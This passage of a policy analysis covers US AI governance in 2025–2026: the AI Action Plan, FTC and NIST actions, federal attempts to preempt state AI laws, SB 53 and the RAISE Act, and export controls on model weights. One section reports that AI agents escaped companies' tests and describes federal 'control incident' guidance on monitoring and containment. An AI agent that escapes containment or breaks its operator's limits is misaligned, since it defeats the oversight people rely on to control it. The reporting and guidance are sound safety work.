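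Still, the center's tests do not seem to have influenced the government's most important decisions. Its staff apparently examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on what followed. The safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their new models that summer listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Britain had also removed "safety" from its institute's name, four months before Lutnick renamed the American center, so the American center's weakness probably has more to do with its budget and standing in Washington than with its name.

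## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It contains more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies, most of them about adopting AI faster, building data centers and selling American technology abroad. The plan does not mention licenses for AI developers, but it recommends testing frontier models for dangers to national security and proposes stricter rules than Biden's on DNA screening and chipmaking exports. The plan changed no law by itself, and by late August 2026 agencies had completed only seven of its recommendations.

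### From the call for comments to publication

Trump's order of January 23, 2025, gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan. On February 6, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited anyone to submit up to 15 pages of suggestions by March 15. The suggested topics included chips, energy, and "risks, regulation and governance".

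The notice described Biden's order as "imposing burdensome government requirements" on private developers. In the July plan, the White House wrote instead that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The second description is more accurate, because the Biden administration never finished the rule on regular reports.

The White House (2025) received more than 10,000 comments and published them in April. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that about 755 came from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organizations, including the leading AI developers. The rest came from individuals, nearly all of whom worried that AI companies were infringing copyright when they trained their models.

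The plan does not mention copyright, although Trump discussed it in his speech launching the plan. Many organizations had also asked in their comments for a federal privacy law and for guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, and the plan proposed neither. They did get much of what they wanted on worker training and the power grid. Few had asked for action against "woke AI", which became one of the plan's priorities, so the administration was not simply following the comments. The comments are also a poor guide to public opinion, since people choose whether to submit them.

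According to Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, then a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the plan's main staff drafter. Science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, then serving as national security adviser, signed the introduction. Trump presented the plan at a Washington summit hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum, a technology and security group, and the All-In podcast.

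### A plan without legal force

The White House said the plan's objective was "to articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver for the American people", and each list of actions is headed "Recommended Policy Actions". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler called the plan "not self-executing", meaning that nothing changes until an agency acts. The agency also needs its own legal authority to act, because the plan grants none.

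Agencies have sometimes treated the plan as more than advice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote in December 2025 that the plan "requires" it to review its past orders. This wording overstates the plan's legal force, though officials who owe their jobs to the president have good reason to follow his advisers' recommendations.

Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, noted in *Five Things to Know from Today’s White House AI Action Plan* that the plan did not call for large federal appropriations. Agencies would have to pay for most of the work from their existing budgets or ask Congress for more money.

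### The search for rules that hinder AI

The White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommended that the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were holding AI back. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would work with every agency to revise or repeal formal rules, guidance documents, policy statements and agreements between agencies that "unnecessarily" hindered AI.

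OMB's part was based on Executive Order 14192, a general deregulation order that Trump signed on January 31, 2025. OMB can press an agency to drop a rule, but the agency itself has to repeal it. Guidance is usually much easier to withdraw than a formal rule, so a search like this can affect guidance sooner.

OSTP put its question to the public in September 2025. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a detailed audit by the Wilson Center, counts this as the start of the promised review but does not name a federal rule that agencies repealed as a result. This may be partly because few federal rules were specifically about AI. A search would mostly find general rules, such as those for medical products, which protect patients whether or not a product uses AI.

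The plan identified health care as a field where complex regulation slowed the adoption of AI. It proposed "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies could test AI tools quickly while sharing their data and results. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would enable them.

The White House wanted agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. This proposal later became part of a larger campaign against state AI laws.

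### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban covers AI products like any others, so the FTC could pursue AI companies without a special AI law.

The White House recommended reviewing finished FTC cases and every FTC investigation begun under Biden, the latter to make sure that none relied on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC can reopen its own orders if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it, but it normally has to give the company notice and a chance to respond. A court order is harder to change because a judge has to agree.

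According to Inside Privacy, the first result came on December 22, 2025, when the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. The order, a Biden-era settlement, had barred Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews. The FTC had alleged that some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, and that the tool could flood the market with false ones.

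The FTC concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that Rytr had not broken the law. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review made with the tool, or that Rytr knew its customers were deceiving people. It also acknowledged that the tool had a legitimate use, writing a first draft for the customer to edit. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and now chaired the Commission, had argued that the same theory could condemn the makers of pencils and paper.

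The FTC had good grounds for its point about the missing evidence, but the pencil comparison is weaker. The 2024 order covered only services dedicated to or marketed for writing reviews, so a general writing assistant could have stayed on the market. Unlike a pencil, a review-writing service can also produce large numbers of reviews quickly.

The FTC would probably have made this decision without the plan. Ferguson had opposed the case ten months before the White House published the plan, and the FTC was reopening many kinds of old orders. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit counted more reopenings in 2025 than in any earlier year. The FTC also promised to keep acting against companies that use AI to break the law or deceive customers about what their AI can do. It cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had sold what it called a robot lawyer.

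### NIST's risk framework

The White House asked NIST to remove any mention of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had written the framework in response to a 2020 law and could revise it without congressional approval.

This deletion would not end any legal duty, because companies follow the framework voluntarily. It would also remove little text. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Unpacking Trump’s AI Action Plan* that the framework did not explicitly mention misinformation or climate change. It did discuss AI's effect on the environment and recommend that a "diverse team" inform decisions about AI risks.

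In August 2026, more than a year after the plan's release, a notice on NIST's website still described the revision of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as in progress. Many of the organizations that commented on the plan had praised the framework, and some wanted the government to build on it.

### The three executive orders

Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the plan's release. Unlike the plan, they bind federal agencies.

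The order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" directs agencies to buy only AI products that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". It relies on the government's power as a customer, so developers that do not sell to the government can ignore it. Lima-Strong found little detail in the order about how agencies would judge neutrality, a question left to later guidance.

This order fits awkwardly into a deregulatory package. The White House promised in the plan that government policy would not interfere with free speech, yet the order gives officials a reason to examine a model's output about politics. A defender could reply that every customer may choose what to buy. That argument works well for a chatbot used only inside an agency, but less well if a company has to change the model it sells to everyone to keep its federal contracts.

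**Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure** directs agencies to speed up environmental permits and offer federal land and financial support for qualifying projects. Data centers could also use FAST-41, a process created by a 2015 law to coordinate permits for large projects. A QTS data center expansion in Richmond was the first covered by FAST-41, followed by a campus in Ohio.

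The Energy Department chose four federal sites for a first round of data centers. It had already identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, before the plan was released. The Wilson Center found that agencies were using the new process but could not show that permits were arriving faster.

**Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack** created a program in the Commerce Department to help groups of companies sell complete packages of chips, models, software and applications abroad. The program opened in October 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*. It had received 78 applications by August 27, 2026, but Commerce had not publicly named a winning package, and the government's export lenders had not announced financing for one.

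### What the plan kept or added on risk

The plan also contains a good deal about the dangers of AI, mostly framed as problems of national security.

#### Interpretability and control

The White House wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It recommended a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on how to explain why a model produced a particular output (interpretability), keep a model within set limits (control), and make a model harder to fool with hostile inputs (robustness). The plan also proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems.

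The stated military reason was that the government cannot rely on an unpredictable model when lives are at stake. Biden's order had treated loss of human control as a danger to the public, but researchers could do much the same work for either reason. The Wilson Center's audit reports no results from the program.

#### Testing frontier models

The White House accepted that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", naming cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It recommended that CAISI test frontier models for these dangers in partnership with their developers. This continued the work CAISI had done under its former name, the AI Safety Institute.

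The plan argued that because American companies were ahead, the dangers found in their models would probably appear later in models built by adversaries. Testing American models would therefore give the government early warning about foreign ones. This reason for testing could appeal even to opponents of regulation.

The plan also repeated Lutnick's June instruction to search foreign models for backdoors and hostile influence, and called for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. The White House made recruitment harder when it removed CAISI's new director in April 2026.

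CAISI published several evaluations in the plan's first year, but the Wilson Center found no public evidence that agencies used the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure. In July 2026 NIST launched a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models in selected areas using data exclusive to the program (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

#### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

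Researchers can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Careful suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks matter for AI because someone who used a model to design a harmful pathogen would still need to obtain the genetic material.

The Biden administration's 2024 screening framework already required recipients of federal life-science funding to use suppliers that attested to following its practices. In the plan, the White House proposed extending the requirement to all institutions receiving federal research funding and enforcing it "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, so that a customer refused by one company could not simply try another.

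This was among the plan's clearest calls for more regulation, and agencies had not visibly carried it out. The Wilson Center found neither a stricter replacement for the 2024 framework nor a system for sharing customer data. It acknowledged that some work might be secret. But a secret enforcement system would be of limited use, because laboratories need to know the rules they have to follow.

#### Responding to incidents

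The White House wanted the government to prepare for AI failures that could disrupt critical services. It recommended adding AI to existing guides for cyber incidents and setting up a center where infrastructure companies could share information about threats. These proposals built more on established cybersecurity practice than on Biden's AI order.

NIST held a workshop for more than 400 people in May 2026 and published the findings in November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) links the work to the Action Plan. NIST was still planning to update its main guide to incident response.

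More specific guidance came in October 2026, after AI agents had escaped from several companies' tests. NIST's CAISI (by then renamed) wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) jointly with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's limits.

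The three agencies recommend ten practices, including monitoring agents, saving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking that containment works before restarting. The ninth is to notify the government, but this is voluntary, so a company whose agent broke out of a test could decide not to report it. The agencies are therefore asking for some of the same openness that Biden's reporting duty required.

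#### Enforcing export controls

The administration wanted stricter enforcement of export controls and some new rules. Biden had already restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The White House noted that many components of chipmaking machines remained uncontrolled and asked the Commerce Department to restrict them too. It also wanted officials to explore features that verify a chip's location, which could reveal smuggling to forbidden countries.

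The White House wanted allies to adopt export controls similar to its own. If they sold China what American companies could not, it suggested using tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Despite the proposed tightening, the administration had not made major revisions to Biden's controls on chips and chipmaking equipment by August 2026, according to the Wilson Center.

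### Licensing, reporting and approval

The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) does not require licenses for AI developers or models, replace Biden's reporting duty, or require approval before a model's release. Its most direct statement about releases is in a passage on open-weight models, where the White House calls the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

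In the summer of 2025, Alder could therefore have released its model without telling any federal agency. The plan called for agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects with national security implications, but for American projects, the government would depend largely on what companies chose to share.

The AI Action Plan leaves some room for regulation in one sentence, which suggests that regulators should eventually look at using evaluations when they apply current laws to AI. For example, a medical regulator could use a standard test to decide whether an AI diagnostic tool met the regulator's existing requirements. The test would cover only that use of AI and would not give the regulator control over the underlying model.

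The plan does not mention licensing, which suggests that officials no longer considered it a serious threat. The White House attacked Biden's order, state AI laws, FTC cases and environmental permits. If officials had still been worried about licensing, they would have had every reason to attack it too, and it would have been an easier target than NIST's voluntary framework. The administration did not object to licenses in general, since export controls work through them.

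### What agencies had delivered by late 2026

The Wilson Center divided the plan into 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence of progress on each. As of August 27, 2026, it found that agencies had completed seven, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify any progress on the other 33.

About three in five recommendations had therefore produced at least a partial result, which is substantial for a plan with no legal force. The measure is generous, however, because it counted a recommendation as complete once an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as a guide or a new program, whether or not it had worked. It could also miss some progress, since some of the 33 unverified recommendations concerned defense and intelligence, where agencies may have acted in secret.

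The table adds examples from other parts of the plan.

| Recommendation | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing power for academic researchers | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students supported |
| A financial market where startups could buy computing power | No federal market; private companies announced their own plans |
| A shared system for buying AI across agencies | In operation, but with little evidence of better purchases |
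| Automated laboratories for science | $400 million network announced |
| Retraining for workers | About $50 million in grants announced |
| Standards for high-security data centers | NIST published an initial draft |
| Research on Chinese censorship in AI models | Begun in 2025, then missing from CAISI's later reports |
| Frontier model testing led by CAISI | Partly overtaken when Trump gave classified cyber testing to other agencies in June 2026 |

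The most visible progress was in federal agencies' own use of AI. The Pentagon opened an AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and GovCIO Media reported that it had more than 1.5 million users by the following June. Construction was slower. The Wilson Center could not attribute any completed data center or new supply of electricity to the plan, and blamed this mainly on the difficulty of building infrastructure in the United States.

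The administration departed furthest from the plan in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The plan had discussed export controls only for chips and other hardware. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) found that the plan's emphasis on national security now seemed prescient, but that the White House had strayed from the plan when responding to security problems, which left the market uncertain.

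### Did the plan mainly serve large companies?

Edwards (2025) reports in *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation* that critics called the plan a favor to Big Tech as soon as it appeared. A collection of reactions kept by the American Presidency Project includes praise from business groups such as the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, and the Business Software Alliance.

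Who could use the plan's benefits is better evidence of whom it favors than who praised it. Few companies build data centers large enough to need federal land and special permits. The export program allows smaller firms to join a group, but any group offering a complete package needs access to advanced chips and leading models, which only a few companies make.

The plan included help for smaller competitors. The White House wanted startups to have cheaper access to computing power, and it supported open-weight models partly because startups could use them without depending on a large supplier. The only cancellation of an FTC order also benefited a small company.

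The administration delivered less of this help than the plan promised. Academic researchers gained access to computing power, but the federal government did not set up a market in it for startups. The Wilson Center also found that small startups struggled with the government's slow purchasing process. The criticism is therefore more accurate about the plan's results than about its text.

Supporters could argue that the plan kept the useful safety work and removed the rest. The White House proposed to strengthen testing for weapons risks, DNA screening and chip controls, all of which had roots in the Biden years. For someone worried mainly about terrorists or hostile states, the plan was considerably better than the administration's speeches suggested.

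That defense is less convincing to someone worried about discrimination, privacy or an AI system that harms the public with no enemy involved. The IAPP found no clear guidance on regulating high-risk uses. Even on national security, the testing depended on companies' consent, and agencies had not visibly delivered the tougher DNA screening.

The plan also removed little federal regulation of AI in its first year. The clearest example of what it did remove was a settlement that had stopped one small company from selling a review generator.

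## Federal efforts to block state AI laws

By the summer of 2025, the administration had few federal AI rules left to remove, but state legislatures kept passing their own. Its allies in Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. A second attempt to block state laws failed in Congress in December. Trump then signed an executive order that relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. The order put pressure on some states, but it could not cancel their laws.

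### Why the president needed Congress

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state AI rules with one clear sentence in a statute. A federal agency can sometimes do the same through a regulation, but only under a power Congress has given it. Courts also recognize implied preemption, in which a state law is preempted if a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

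An executive order does not block state AI laws by itself, because it directs federal officials, not state governments. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested each federal preemption move since December 2025, still held that view a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

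The administration's own deregulation also made implied preemption harder to argue. The argument requires a conflict between state and federal law, and Trump had revoked Biden's order without replacing its rules for developers.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the ban in the budget bill that Trump called the "big, beautiful" bill. The House text barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and criminal laws. It did not create any federal AI rules to replace the blocked state and local ones. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025.

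The budget procedure allowed the Senate to pass the bill with a simple majority, but provisions had to affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, and that others thought their states already had valuable AI rules. Republican critics also warned of deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), lost jobs and damage to states' rights, according to The Markup (2025).

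Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium. Blackburn feared that technology companies would use the moratorium to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". According to MeriTalk, she wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked state AI laws. More than 260 state lawmakers had also written to Congress to oppose the moratorium.

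The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1, during a voting session that lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

Cruz's vote suggests that not all 99 senators in the majority opposed preemption. Once the compromise had collapsed, Republicans who liked the idea gained nothing by defending it. The Markup attributed the defeat to a handful of Republican dissenters. That was enough because Republicans had few votes to spare. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

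The vote still shows that support for deregulation was much weaker outside the White House than Republican control of Congress suggested. The moratorium failed even though the bill containing it needed no Democratic votes, and its Republican critics wanted to protect existing rules. But they were not asking for a federal AI regulator, and Blackburn was open to preemption if Congress first wrote its own protections.

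In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump promoted the idea on social media the next day (Alvarez, Center for American Progress, 2025), but the final bill in December did not include it. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat of the year in trying to change AI policy through Congress. The proposal again offered no federal framework in exchange for the state laws it would override. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that this omission caused both failures.

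### The Action Plan's weaker version

The White House's AI Action Plan came out three weeks after the Senate vote. It recommended that agencies with AI-related grants consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and limit funding if those rules might make the funding less effective. It also recognized states' right to pass prudent laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.

The plan also called for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, to review whether state AI laws interfered with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. This gave the FCC few grounds for challenging state AI laws, because the Act governs communications networks. A state law about how a bank uses AI to judge mortgage applications, for example, would rarely affect those networks.

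### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed a much more aggressive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he complained that states were creating "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", embedding ideological bias in models, and sometimes regulating beyond their borders. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", and gave agencies tasks to carry out until it did.

| Task | Due | Known result |
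|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created; the department joined one lawsuit in April and supported another in August |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by April 24 |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Delayed; guidance on the money still pending on September 30 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Draft published in July |
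| FCC proceeding on a federal reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Dependent on the list |
| Recommendation to Congress | No date | Four pages, published in March |

All three tasks due on March 11 were late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) blamed this partly on the difficulty of inventing policies that would survive in court.

#### The lawsuits

The order suggested two main legal arguments for the task force. The first was that existing federal regulations preempted the state laws, although few such regulations existed. The second was that the state laws unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce. Courts strike down some state laws for that reason, especially those that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere raised nearly all of it.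 A state that regulates AI products sold to its own residents could rely on that decision.

The Justice Department's first target was Colorado. A 2024 Colorado law required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as those about mortgages, college admissions and jobs. It was the only state law Trump criticized by name in the order. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026, and the department joined the case two weeks later. The law firm Proskauer believed this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

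The Justice Department objected that the law exempted algorithms designed to advance diversity or "redress historic discrimination". This argument does not depend on preemption, so the lack of federal AI rules does not weaken it, but it is of little use against state laws unrelated to discrimination. The department did not immediately answer when asked whether the case was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

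Jenner & Block reported that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it. The state then changed the law. By July, Arnold & Porter (2026) described it as "since-revised", and *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the regulations as already repealed. The federal lawsuit may have encouraged the change, but Colorado legislators had been trying to amend the law and delay its June 30 start before the department got involved.

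In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The technology uses AI to create fake nude images of people. Blackburn had warned that the moratorium could prevent states from protecting people against such abuses. Trump's order exempted child safety laws from the preemption that his advisers would recommend to Congress, but the exemption did not limit the lawsuits.

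Neither case concerned a law on frontier models. In November 2026, the Justice Department created another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its job is much broader than challenging state laws.

#### The broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The administration later cut the cost of the planned networks, which left about $21 billion over. The order directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD funds meant for anything other than building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order also told agencies to consider giving other grants only to states that promised not to enforce their AI laws while they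 received the money.

This went well beyond the Action Plan, under which agencies would only have considered a state's rules when making awards. It was also legally risky. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but courts expect those conditions to be clear and related to the grant's purpose, and Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created BEAD.

The Commerce office that runs BEAD postponed its guidance in March, citing the many comments it had received (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). In September it decided to first spend some of the money on connecting more homes and businesses, and to settle other uses once it had a better idea of the cost. That process could take up to 277 days, until about June 2027. A researcher quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*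 (2026) estimated that the extra connections could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. That would leave $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion for the administration to withhold.

In May 2026, Louisiana legislators halted several AI bills after the White House threatened the state's BEAD funding, according to longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026), a repost of a Broadband Breakfast story. The administration had not yet defined an "onerous" law, which may have helped its effort because legislators could not tell which bills were safe. Axios also found that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked.

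The pressure may work less well on Democratic states. Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that when California accepted its BEAD funding in November, it disputed conditions affecting its net neutrality and telephone service rules. He did not report a dispute over AI.

#### The FTC's theory

Trump asked the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws requiring changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that if a developer alters accurate results to comply with a state ban on AI decisions that disadvantage a protected group, and doesn't tell its customers, it deceives them and breaks federal law. On this view, federal law overrides the state law because the developer cannot obey both.

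The FTC applied this reasoning to Colorado's law in the draft it published in July, after the state had revised the law. The second step is the weakest. A developer might comply by removing an irrelevant factor from its model, which could make the results fairer without making them false. It could also tell customers about any adjustment, which would remove the deception.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued in its comments that the FTC could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not displaced. It also objected that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs were accurate enough. The draft would add federal regulation, because the FTC would act against companies that steered their models toward undisclosed goals, ideological or otherwise.

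### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main state laws on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate removed the moratorium, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as Biden's order. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours for the most urgent. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

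The RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties on large developers from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires a license. If the hypothetical company Alder earned enough to be covered, it could release its model next month without either state's approval, as long as it followed its plan and published the required information. California could fine Alder for hiding a serious incident but could not use SB 53 to refuse permission for the release.

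Trump's order could still affect such laws. The Commerce Department's list had to include any law that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The order also told the FCC to consider a national reporting standard, partly as a way to preempt conflicting state laws. Trump had cancelled Biden's reporting requirement less than a year earlier.

### A patchwork or a gap

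Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules for a product they sell nationwide. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump considers this patchwork too risky in a race with China. S&P Global (2025) cites an industry association's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The association represents technology companies, and judging the pause would also require a comparable estimate of the harm that state laws would prevent.

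The cost argument is strongest for laws like Colorado's original one, which covered businesses that used AI as well as those that built it. A small lender operating in five states might need five different compliance programs. The argument is much weaker for SB 53, because a startup is unlikely to exceed the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The largest developers can also use much of the same safety plan in California and New York.

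Preemption without a federal standard would leave general laws against fraud and discrimination in force, but critics are nearly right that nothing would replace the state laws on frontier models. Without SB 53, Alder would have no general duty to report a dangerous incident to any American government. A ten-year moratorium would also have given companies less reason to seek a federal standard, because it would already have freed them from the state rules.

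### The 2026 legislative framework

The White House published its recommendation to Congress in March 2026. Axios described the four-page document as a list of priorities that Congress would have to turn into law. The December order had already ruled out preempting state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centers, and state laws on states' own use of AI.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that addressed the main objection to the earlier attempts. It would require large developers to deal with catastrophic risks and disclose them, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This ban was narrower and much shorter than the 2025 moratorium,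 but a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

A Senate draft reported in September also combined preemption with new duties for developers. Congress was still far from agreement, and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Later that month, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, so any preemption bill will need their support from January 2027.

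## Government power over the release of a model

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a new family of models. It used export control law against Anthropic. Biden's officials had used the same law in their last week in office to require licenses for sending some model weights abroad. Trump's officials had called that rule "ill-conceived" and refused to enforce it.

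Trump's order on frontier models, signed ten days before the action against Anthropic, disclaims any licensing requirement. Critics on the left and the libertarian right argue that the administration created one anyway.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that exporting the most advanced models raised the risk of theft, even when the recipient was a trusted company in an allied country.

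Most of the rule concerned AI chips. BIS required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, but largely exempted 18 close allies and capped how many chips most other countries could buy. It wanted to keep the largest training clusters, and with them the ability to make frontier models, in places with a low risk of diversion to adversaries.

BIS also created a license requirement for model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training took at least 10^26 operations. Biden had used the same compute threshold for his reporting duty in 2023. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that BIS would raise the number over time. A developer needed a license to send covered weights to anyone in any foreign country, but the exceptions were large:

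- **Open models.** BIS did not control weights that a developer had published.
- **Weaker closed models.** A closed model needed no license if it was less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold.
- **Secure storage.** Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could send weights abroad without applying, as long as the weights went to a facility that met BIS's security standards. This exception did not cover China, Russia and about twenty other restricted countries.
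- **Foreign employees.** Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States normally counts as an export. According to Perkins Coie, the weights rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or an allied country.

Outside these exceptions, BIS planned to refuse most applications. Mintz's *Out with a Bang* reported a presumption of denial for all closed weights, but Gibson Dunn and the National Law Review described a presumption of approval for allied countries. The difference mattered little to American developers, because the storage exception would have covered most of what they wanted to send to allies.

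BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Nearly all advanced chips depend on some American technology, so the claim would have covered almost every closed frontier model in the world. Gibson Dunn called its scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it.

### How close this came to a license

The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest Biden came to licensing frontier models. His reporting requirement did not let officials act on the information they received. Under the Diffusion Rule, officials could refuse a company permission to export a model's weights, and exporting them anyway would be illegal. Congress had already authorized such controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so BIS did not need a new statute, as it would have for a domestic license.

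The hypothetical company Alder, whose model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, could still have trained it and sold access to Americans without asking permission. It could also have served foreign customers through an app or a programming interface, because BIS expressly placed no new restrictions on such access. Alder would have needed a license or an exception only to copy the weights to a server abroad or give them to a foreign person.

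Alder would have needed a license to sell the weights to a Chinese company, and BIS would almost certainly have refused it. But Alder could legally have posted the same weights online, where the company could have downloaded them for free. BIS accepted this gap partly because the best open models were then weaker than the best closed ones. A license requirement for releasing models would instead have put the tighter control on open publication, because it is the only kind of release a developer cannot take back.

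### Shelved but not repealed

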